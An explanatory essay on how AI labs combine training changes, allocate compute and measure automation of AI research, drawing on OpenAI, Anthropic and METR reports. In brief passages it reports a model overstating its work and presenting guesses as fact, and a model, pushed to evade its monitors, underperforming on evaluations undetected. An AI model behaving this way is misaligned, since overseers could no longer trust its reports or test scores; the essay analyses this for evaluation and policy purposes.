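An idea that passes its tests at a frontier lab still has to go into the same training run as other teams' changes. While one team works on the optimiser, others are changing the data, the architecture, the post-training and the evaluations. OpenAI describes five steps that all have to go right: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the winning idea into the main run. If each step independently worked 90% of the time, all five would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

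### How many people build a model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, lists 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. Pretraining the family's largest model took about 3% as much compute as Llama 3. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's open models, lists its contributors alphabetically and already has 88 names by Hauth.

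Some reports also show who did what. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) credits 17 people with data and model development, eight with architecture, eight with evaluation and three with the software that runs the finished model. Such lists are only a rough guide to effort, since they don't show how much time each person spent.

When many teams work together, keeping up with colleagues takes a lot of work. In February 2025, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was in about 120 chat rooms related to Gemini, the company's main model family. Google had also put about 50 desks in a kitchen area, where people could hear what their neighbours had already tried.

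### Ten changes make 1,024 recipes

Suppose ten teams each bring a change that lowers the loss in a proxy experiment. Any two of these changes might interfere with each other, and there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The lab can include or leave out each change, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible recipes. If testing a recipe took one night on the reproducer's eight chips, testing all 1,024 would take nearly three years.

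Two changes interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Measuring this takes four runs, one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both:

interaction = L(both) − L(A) − L(B) + L(neither)

Suppose the current recipe has a loss of 2.331. Change A lowers it to 2.321, change B lowers it to 2.323, and the two together lower it to 2.319. The separate gains add up to 0.018, but the combined gain is only 0.012, so the interaction is 0.006.

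Random variation makes this interaction hard to detect. If each measured loss has a standard error of 0.004, an interaction calculated from four of them has a standard error of 0.008, which is larger than the interaction. Measuring all 45 pairs takes 56 runs (one baseline, ten single changes and 45 pairs). Reducing the standard error of each interaction to 0.002 would mean doing each run 16 times, or 896 runs.

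Labs therefore take shortcuts. A team can add changes one at a time and keep those that help, which takes only 11 runs. But the result can depend on the order, and the team will miss changes that only work together, such as a new architecture that needs a lower learning rate. Or the team can start with all ten changes and test removing each one separately, as the ScaleRL paper did with its reinforcement learning recipe. If two changes fix the same weakness, removing either one does no harm, so both look unnecessary, even though removing both would make the model worse.

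Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, described Google's approach on the same podcast. Researchers try ideas in a small, simple codebase, scale up the promising ones separately, and then stack them to see whether they work together. Asked how often improvements fail to stack, he said "50% of the time", an offhand estimate that didn't specify whether he meant pairs or larger bundles. According to Dean, most ideas never reach the stacking stage, so these failures come from changes that had already looked good on their own.

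Shazeer also said that every researcher wants their own invention in the model, but that each addition can make the system slower and riskier. Somebody therefore has to reject some changes that work.

### An optimiser, a memory saver and a stability fix

Public training reports document one such conflict, which began with the optimiser Muon. To predict the next token, a model compares a list of numbers for the current token, called the query (q), with a similar list for each earlier token, called the key (k). The score q·k determines how strongly the model attends to that earlier token. Training can become unstable if these scores get too large, and *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model trained with Muon, describes them growing under that optimiser. A lab that adopts Muon may therefore need a way to limit them.

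QK norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard size, performed best overall in the experiments of *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025). Unfortunately, it conflicts with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design from DeepSeek that saves memory when the model is answering users. An ordinary model has to store the keys of all earlier tokens. With MLA, it stores a shorter code, c, for each token, and a fixed matrix W could turn the code back into a key (k = Wc). The model never has to do this, because

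q·(Wc) = (Wᵀq)·c

It multiplies the query by Wᵀ once and compares the result directly with all the stored codes.

QK norm prevents this shortcut because it divides each key by that key's own size. If one key has size 2 and the next has size 5, no single adjustment to the query can correct for both. *MLAfication* (2026) explains that the model would have to rebuild every key or store an extra number for every token, both of which depart from the standard efficient method.

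Each of these changes makes sense to the team that proposes it. The optimiser team wants faster training, the people watching the run want stable scores, and the team that serves the model wants to save memory. Testing all three together might still miss the problem if the test measured only the loss, because the conflict appears when the finished model generates text.

Moonshot avoided the conflict in Kimi K2 by using QK-Clip instead, which *Motif 3* also adopted. After an update, QK-Clip shrinks the query and key weights in any attention head whose scores have passed a limit. But in the 2025 experiments, it didn't prevent instability at the highest learning rate. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) later showed how to combine QK norm with MLA. On a model with 400 million weights, the combination kept the scores lower than QK-Clip did. The paper came out about 11 months after Moonshot's report on Kimi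 K2, and a lab with a training run to start might not have been able to wait that long.

### Staging changes and merging models

Some changes work only if a lab introduces them at the right time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of the earlier text. DeepSeek trained the smaller model with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, then introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens. The larger model needed ordinary attention for longer. When order matters, a lab has even more options to consider, since ten changes can be introduced one at a time in about 3.6 million orders.

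DeepSeek also kept many components "to minimize risk" because they had passed preliminary tests, and it acknowledges that this made the design relatively complex. It plans to find out later which parts are essential. This seems sensible, because it would have to test each removal too.

In post-training, teams can work separately for longer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes using reinforcement learning to train five copies of the university's largest model, each in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. The team then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes and kept most of each copy's gains. The team used more training to address the gaps it found when testing the merged model. DeepSeek also trains specialists separately, but then trains a single model to imitate them.

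Training specialists separately doesn't always work best. For two of the smaller K2-Horizon models, the coding specialist did better when it started from a copy already trained on maths. For the smallest model, maths training made the answers lose variety, so the team alternated between maths and coding training.

The Olmo 3 team combined separate and joint work when choosing data for a late stage of pretraining. Researchers first tested individual data sources independently, using little compute. In five major rounds of central tests, the team then trained models on combinations of these sources and checked each model's quality and how well it responded to post-training. They checked the response to post-training because a dataset that improves the pretrained model could make the next team's work harder.

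### Dividing the chips

Each of these tests uses chips that another team could have used. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, and only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

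These are Epoch AI's estimates, based partly on investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Combining the low figures gives $130 million, and combining the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The 10% figure is therefore very uncertain, but even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the budget.

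Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, using spending from mid-2024 to autumn 2025. Final runs took 22.6% of the development compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation better than Z.ai. OpenAI's spending on development compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but there is no matching estimate of how OpenAI divided it.

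A lab can't judge each team's request for chips separately, because the value of one project depends on the others. Suppose a new optimiser and a new data mixture would each cut the compute needed for the final run by 10%. Together they would cut it by 19% if their effects are independent, but by only 10% if the effects overlap completely, in which case the second project to finish adds nothing.

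Labs can also move chips between projects quickly. In August 2026, new security restrictions cut the GPU allocation for Astra-class models by a further 59.2% in a week. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures come from OpenAI's analysis of its reinforcement learning workloads.

The percentages also show roughly how large the two groups were. For every 100 GPUs that Astra-class models had before the restrictions, they lost 59.2 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2% of what the other models had before, so they started with about 293. Astra-class models' share of the GPUs therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other work ready, although the figures don't show whether it was as valuable as the work it replaced.

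An agent reproducing a paper never has to make choices like these. In PaperBench's main experiments, the agent had one paper, one chip and 12 hours. It didn't have to work around anyone else's changes, and no other team was waiting for the chip.

### Could agents coordinate more easily?

People at a lab spend a lot of time explaining things to each other, and AI agents may do some of this faster or skip it. Epoch AI suggests that agents might not need to write memos if they can communicate in other ways. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project shared findings and code as they worked. Agents also have no careers that would benefit from getting their own inventions into a model, although an agent rewarded only for its own result might promote it as hard as a person would.

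Staff at OpenAI already seem to ask each other for less help. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people.

That is useful, but helping someone fix an experiment is probably one of the easier kinds of coordination to replace. Replacing it may also make it harder for the lab to notice shared bugs. A person who hears the same complaint from five researchers in an afternoon can guess that they all have the same bug, while five separate agents might each work around it without reporting it.

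Better communication also can't remove the interactions between changes. A single agent that knew what every team was doing would still have 1,024 possible recipes to choose from, with noisy measurements and a limited number of chips. It might have foreseen the conflict between QK norm and MLA, because it would know about both. Good guesses like that would save many runs, but there is little public evidence about how well agents would make them. Epoch AI points out that the benchmarks behind well-known forecasts don't test whether an AI can coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success.

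### When review becomes the bottleneck

Agents can also create more work for the people who approve changes to shared code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this problem. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

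1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours to review, so p is 0.75. If an agent writes it in 15 minutes, s is 24 and the whole job gets about 3.6 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the job would get only four times faster. And if the team produces eight changes instead of one, reviewing them takes 16 hours instead of two.

Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change before it goes into the codebase, but such a check would have missed most of the bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents. A human or AI reviewer can also approve two changes that are each correct but don't work together.

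Anthropic says its employees, working with highly capable models, now also come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. If agents helped the ten teams bring 20 good changes to the next run instead of 10, the number of possible recipes would rise from 1,024 to more than a million.

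## What do records from inside labs show that reproduction scores do not?

Labs can check directly how much agents help with their research because they record what the agents did, how long they ran and when a person had to step in. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these records, along with formal judgements of whether their models could automate AI research. Both companies' figures changed a lot during the year, while CORE-Bench scores had almost no room left to change.

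| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The makers of CORE-Bench declare it solved. OpenAI still lists PaperBench among its self-improvement tests. |
| February 2026 | OpenAI leaves PaperBench out of its new system card. Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's sampled research work. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. |
| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's sampled work. |
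| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its researchers. |
| November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. |

The best agents could already score about 95% on CORE-Bench at the start of this period, so their scores couldn't have shown any of the later changes.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the automated AI research tasks it used to give new models. Recent models have passed the best human scores on many of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the company no longer gives these tasks much weight and didn't run them for this model. It still concluded that the model fell well short of its researchers.

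### How the two companies define automated research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. To judge the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

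OpenAI's ratings come from its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels for self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model rates High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model rates Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent better than human research scientists, and another would be several months in which OpenAI made each generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

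A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by being an excellent assistant. Anthropic's threshold is closer to OpenAI's Critical, because it requires a model that could replace the staff or greatly change the pace of research. GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.1 could therefore be equally good at research and still get different results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets High, and GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, doesn't. OpenAI assesses this level with a set of evaluations, including a debugging test on which GPT-6 Astra fell short of High in September. High is defined by a model's effect on researchers, but the tests measure success at tasks, so OpenAI has to judge which scores correspond to having a good assistant.

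In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A PaperBench task fits this description well because it is well defined and takes an expert at least several days. Reproduction tests are therefore reasonable evidence about whether a lab has an automated research intern. They are much weaker evidence about OpenAI's more ambitious next goal, an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to build by March 2028.

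### Why Mythos 5.1 stayed below Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic relied most on the experience of its own staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release. They found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified or ignored key instructions. It also made strategic mistakes, such as repeating an action that wasn't working. Anthropic considers these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models.

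Some of these faults do less harm in a reproduction test than in a lab. Suppose an agent reports that it tuned Adam as carefully as the new optimiser, but it tried only two learning rates for Adam. In PaperBench, the judge reads the code and may notice. At worst, the agent gets a few marks it didn't deserve. At a lab, the team might adopt the new optimiser because of the false report. If someone has to check every such claim, the agent saves much less time than the team would expect from its test scores.

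Anthropic judges the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was a one-off jump, and that progress has since continued at the old rate from a higher level.

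The index is too imprecise to show a recent acceleration. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. Scores have risen by about 1.2 points a month since June 2024, so that interval covers nearly nine months of progress. Three months at twice the usual pace would add only 3.6 extra points. The errors in different models' scores may partly cancel when Anthropic compares them, but a doubling of the pace would still take a while to detect.

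Anthropic also has internal measures of its research pace, and says they show no sustained doubling caused by AI, though it acknowledges that they lag. For example, if a lab measures its pace as an average over the past six months and the pace suddenly doubles, the average will be only 1.5 times the old rate after three months. It will reach twice the old rate after six months, by which time the lab will have made a year's progress at the old rate.

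A steady pace of progress can also hide a large contribution from AI. Anthropic believes its own use of AI has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, and the company's pace would have fallen by half without AI. If AI kept the pace constant, it would have doubled progress compared with no AI, but a chart of progress over time would show no acceleration.

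### How much work the agents do

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent running time had been less than total human working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would be over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

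eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 measures running time, including several agents at once, rather than research output. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each uses 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 workdays. The total is the same whether the four agents do different jobs or all look for the same bug.

OpenAI's data on how often researchers intervened are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

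We can use this to estimate roughly what agents achieved alone. If 70% of such tasks succeeded (an invented figure), fewer than 35% succeeded without an intervention. Some of the assisted successes might not have needed help, because a researcher may step in to save time rather than to prevent a failure. The unaided success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 35% to nearly 70%. An agent taking PaperBench has no colleague to correct it, so its score can't show how much an occasional hint would help. Labs need to know this because their researchers normally work with agents this way.

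OpenAI found that its agents did little high-level planning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the company measured their output in tokens. An agent can recommend dropping a project in 20 words, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small fraction of the output even if agents influenced many decisions. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence that agents don't influence many decisions.

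The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August. Researchers were using coding agents more, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The most open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A reproduction test contains hardly any tasks of this kind.

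OpenAI's success rates include tasks in which a person intervened, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 76%, and ranking the companies by these figures could easily put them in the wrong order. The tasks staff assign also change over time. As staff come to trust an agent more, they may give it harder problems, which lowers its success rate, or they may learn which problems it handles well and give it more of those.

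### Four times the output, less than twice the progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about possible biases or what the question meant.

Even a true fourfold increase in output wouldn't mean fourfold progress. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had increased its overall pace of progress by a factor of less than two. A simple model shows how both figures could be right:

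progress = Wᵃ × K^(1−a)

Here W is the amount of research work, K is the compute for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the work matters. If W quadruples and K stays the same, progress increases by a factor of 4ᵃ, which is 2 if a is 0.5 and about 1.7 if a is 0.4. Under this model, if a is below 0.5, staff who produced four times as much work would less than double the company's progress, because they would still be sharing the same chips.

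### Making a small training run faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

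This task tests research engineering better than rerunning a paper's code does, because it has no published answer and no obvious maximum score. Results improved greatly within a year. But Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

Engineers at a lab have usually already removed most of the waste from its training code. Meta's chips ran at roughly 40% of their peak speed during Llama 3's pretraining, so even perfect code could have done the same calculations only about 2.5 times as fast. A larger gain would have required changing the calculations, for example with a better optimiser, and then showing that the change still worked at full size.

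METR used a similar task, based on NanoGPT, when it tested Mythos 5.1 before release. NanoGPT is a small public program for training language models, and people compete to make it train a model to a given standard as quickly as possible. On METR's version, which has a limited budget, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR thought the result was consistent with an above-trend improvement in some of the skills needed for AI research, although Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks.

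OpenAI also tests its models on NanoGPT, but cautions that a good result doesn't show that a model could run frontier-scale pretraining. An agent can finish many small runs in a day and learn from each one. In a frontier-scale run, it might watch the loss drift for an afternoon and then have to decide whether to return to a checkpoint from a week earlier.

METR's other results suggest that this difference matters. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two METR tests that required the most judgement, an open-ended research task with a written report and a set of conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because feedback in real AI research is often sparser and more expensive than in tests.

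### Surveys and redactions

Anthropic and OpenAI collected most of this evidence themselves, and both have reasons to want particular results. A high rating can require stronger safeguards, which cost money and slow work. But a company also benefits from appearing to lead the field, and OpenAI had publicly promised an automated research intern by September 2026. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High instead of avoiding the question.

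METR's May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February risk report showed the weakness of staff surveys. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of 16 employees, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report didn't adequately support it. It had to rely on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model was automating a key field.

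METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer to a question as a "no". Suppose the other 15 had all answered "no". If 18% of all staff thought a model could replace a researcher, 15 people picked at random would still all say "no" about one time in twenty. A lab where 18% of staff thought this would be in a very different position from one where nobody did.

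A larger survey, like the one of 130 people, reduces sampling error but doesn't help if most people misjudge their own productivity. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them, though the tools are long out of date, so it isn't evidence that today's agents slow people down. When it tested Mythos 5.1, METR suspected that Anthropic's fourfold figure was an overestimate too.

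METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A survey limited to whether a model could replace a researcher would miss such a speedup. METR recommended more detailed answer options and other measures that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic has since put more weight on measures of its research pace, but it removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report because they were sensitive, so the public can't check its statement that AI has not doubled the pace of its research. Informed people disagree on the question these measures address. After seeing much more of the evidence, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

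### What a government could learn from a reproduction score

Suppose that in 2025 a government had decided to start an inquiry as soon as an agent passed 90% on CORE-Bench. The inquiry would have started in December 2025, when Claude was probably still leading under 1% of Anthropic's research work, and eleven months before OpenAI released a model that it rated High. That early warning would have been useful, but the test couldn't have provided another, because no later score could have shown how fast the situation was changing. This is also only one case, so the next government to try this couldn't assume that it had eleven months.

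A low score is harder to interpret. The agent may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have used a poor scaffold, as happened at first with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The model might also do badly on purpose. In tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI hasn't reported the model doing this unprompted in ordinary tests, but a government relying on low scores would have to consider the possibility.

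Reproduction tests are probably most useful for developers that disclose nothing about their internal work, because anyone can test a model that has public weights or is available to paying customers. If several evaluators try hard to get a model to rebuild a well-described result and it still can't, its developer is unlikely to be using it to automate much research. However, the developer might have a better model that it hasn't released, which outsiders can't test.

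Other measures come closer to the work itself, but they are harder for outsiders to use:

| Measure | What outsiders need to see | Can they compare labs? | How a lab could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper reproduction | The model | Yes | Train the model on the public answers |
| Replayed internal problems | Old code, logs and messages | Hardly, since each lab has different problems | Choose unusually easy or hard problems |
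| Share of automated work | Totals and definitions | Only if the labs use the same definitions | Change what counts as a task |
| Inspection | Nearly everything, in confidence | Yes, if the same team visits each lab | Limit the records and staff that inspectors see |

### Replaying old problems

Anthropic's CoBench is the clearest example of a replay test. Anthropic takes a problem its engineers solved and gives the model a copy of the codebase, logs, internal messages and documents from before it was solved. The model has to work out the root cause, and a second model compares its answer with what the engineers found. Like a reproduction test, this has a known answer, but the model has to find the relevant facts in a whole company's records.

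Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which by that standard rules out full replacement. A score above 85% wouldn't establish that a model could replace the staff, because somebody had already decided that each problem in CoBench was worth solving. A model could diagnose every problem and still be bad at choosing what to work on.

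The scores also don't fully match staff's impressions. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations with the same token budget.

A government could make such a test harder to distort by having an outside evaluator choose the problems at random from a lab's records. With 50 problems, a model whose true success rate was 85% could easily score from 75% to 95%, and reducing that margin to five points either way would take about 200 problems. The evaluator would also have to read the lab's code and messages to check that the problems and grading were fair, and those files may contain the lab's most valuable secrets. Each round would need new problems, because a lab may train its next model on its own records, including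 the solutions.

### Counting automated work

Companies can publish the share of work led by AI, such as Anthropic's 26%, at little risk because it reveals almost nothing about a lab's methods. But the share depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose that in one week agents lead 16 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead four that take ten hours each. AI then leads 80% of the work measured by number of tasks, but 29% (16 of 56 hours) measured by the hours a person would need.

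Suppose agents become so cheap that the team gives them 100 small tasks a week instead of 16. AI's share rises to 96% by number of tasks and 71% by time. But people still spend 40 hours on the same four large tasks, so AI hasn't taken over any of their work. The extra small tasks might be very useful, or they might be things nobody would have bothered to do before.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking several kinds of evidence together, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its research spending between staff and capital such as compute, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the company's controls. In the example above, a record of researchers' time would show that the 40 hours hadn't changed. The paper also proposes measuring whether people's ability to oversee research keeps up with its pace, which a reproduction score doesn't measure.

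Spending data can be misread too. A company that doubles its compute budget and keeps the same staff will spend a larger share on capital, even if all the added compute goes to bigger training runs rather than agents. OpenAI's figure of more than $600 a day for the median researcher avoids this problem because it counts only the use of agents. If every lab reported that figure at the same prices, governments could at least see which labs' researchers rely on agents most.

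### Outside evaluators

Inspectors can combine these kinds of evidence and ask about anything that looks odd. When METR tested Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. The employee thought the model was weaker at judgement, which agreed with METR's results.

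This was still a limited check. METR didn't try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, or to estimate how much the model had sped up the company's research. It also used one source that it wasn't allowed to disclose, so readers have to trust METR on that point. Its later review of Anthropic's internal data went much further, but it depended on the company's agreement, which a developer with something to hide could refuse to give.

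METR, an outside reviewer, found the miscounted survey answer in its review of the February risk report without a long visit. It set out its objections and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned in response. A reader with only the public report might have suspected that the survey was too small but couldn't have found the miscounted answer.

### Making companies report

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. It plans to keep publishing data even without such a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. A requirement would prevent companies from publishing only in months when their results look good. It could also impose shared definitions, which the companies don't have. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary and uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation,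 including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Publishing a detailed account of how a lab gets agents to do research has drawbacks for everyone, because it would help competitors do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. A government could reduce this risk by collecting the details in confidence and publishing only totals, or by delaying publication. But Claude's share of Anthropic's work grew so quickly in 2026 that figures published six months late would have been badly out of date.

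Companies would also have more reason to distort the figures once something depended on them. Suppose a law required extra safeguards when AI led half of a lab's research tasks. A lab just below that threshold could count more tasks as collaboration by having people approve each step, even if they never rejected one. An inspector could catch this by checking 100 random tasks to see how often the person had changed anything. The inspector would need to read the lab's private work and understand it well enough to tell real decisions from routine approvals.
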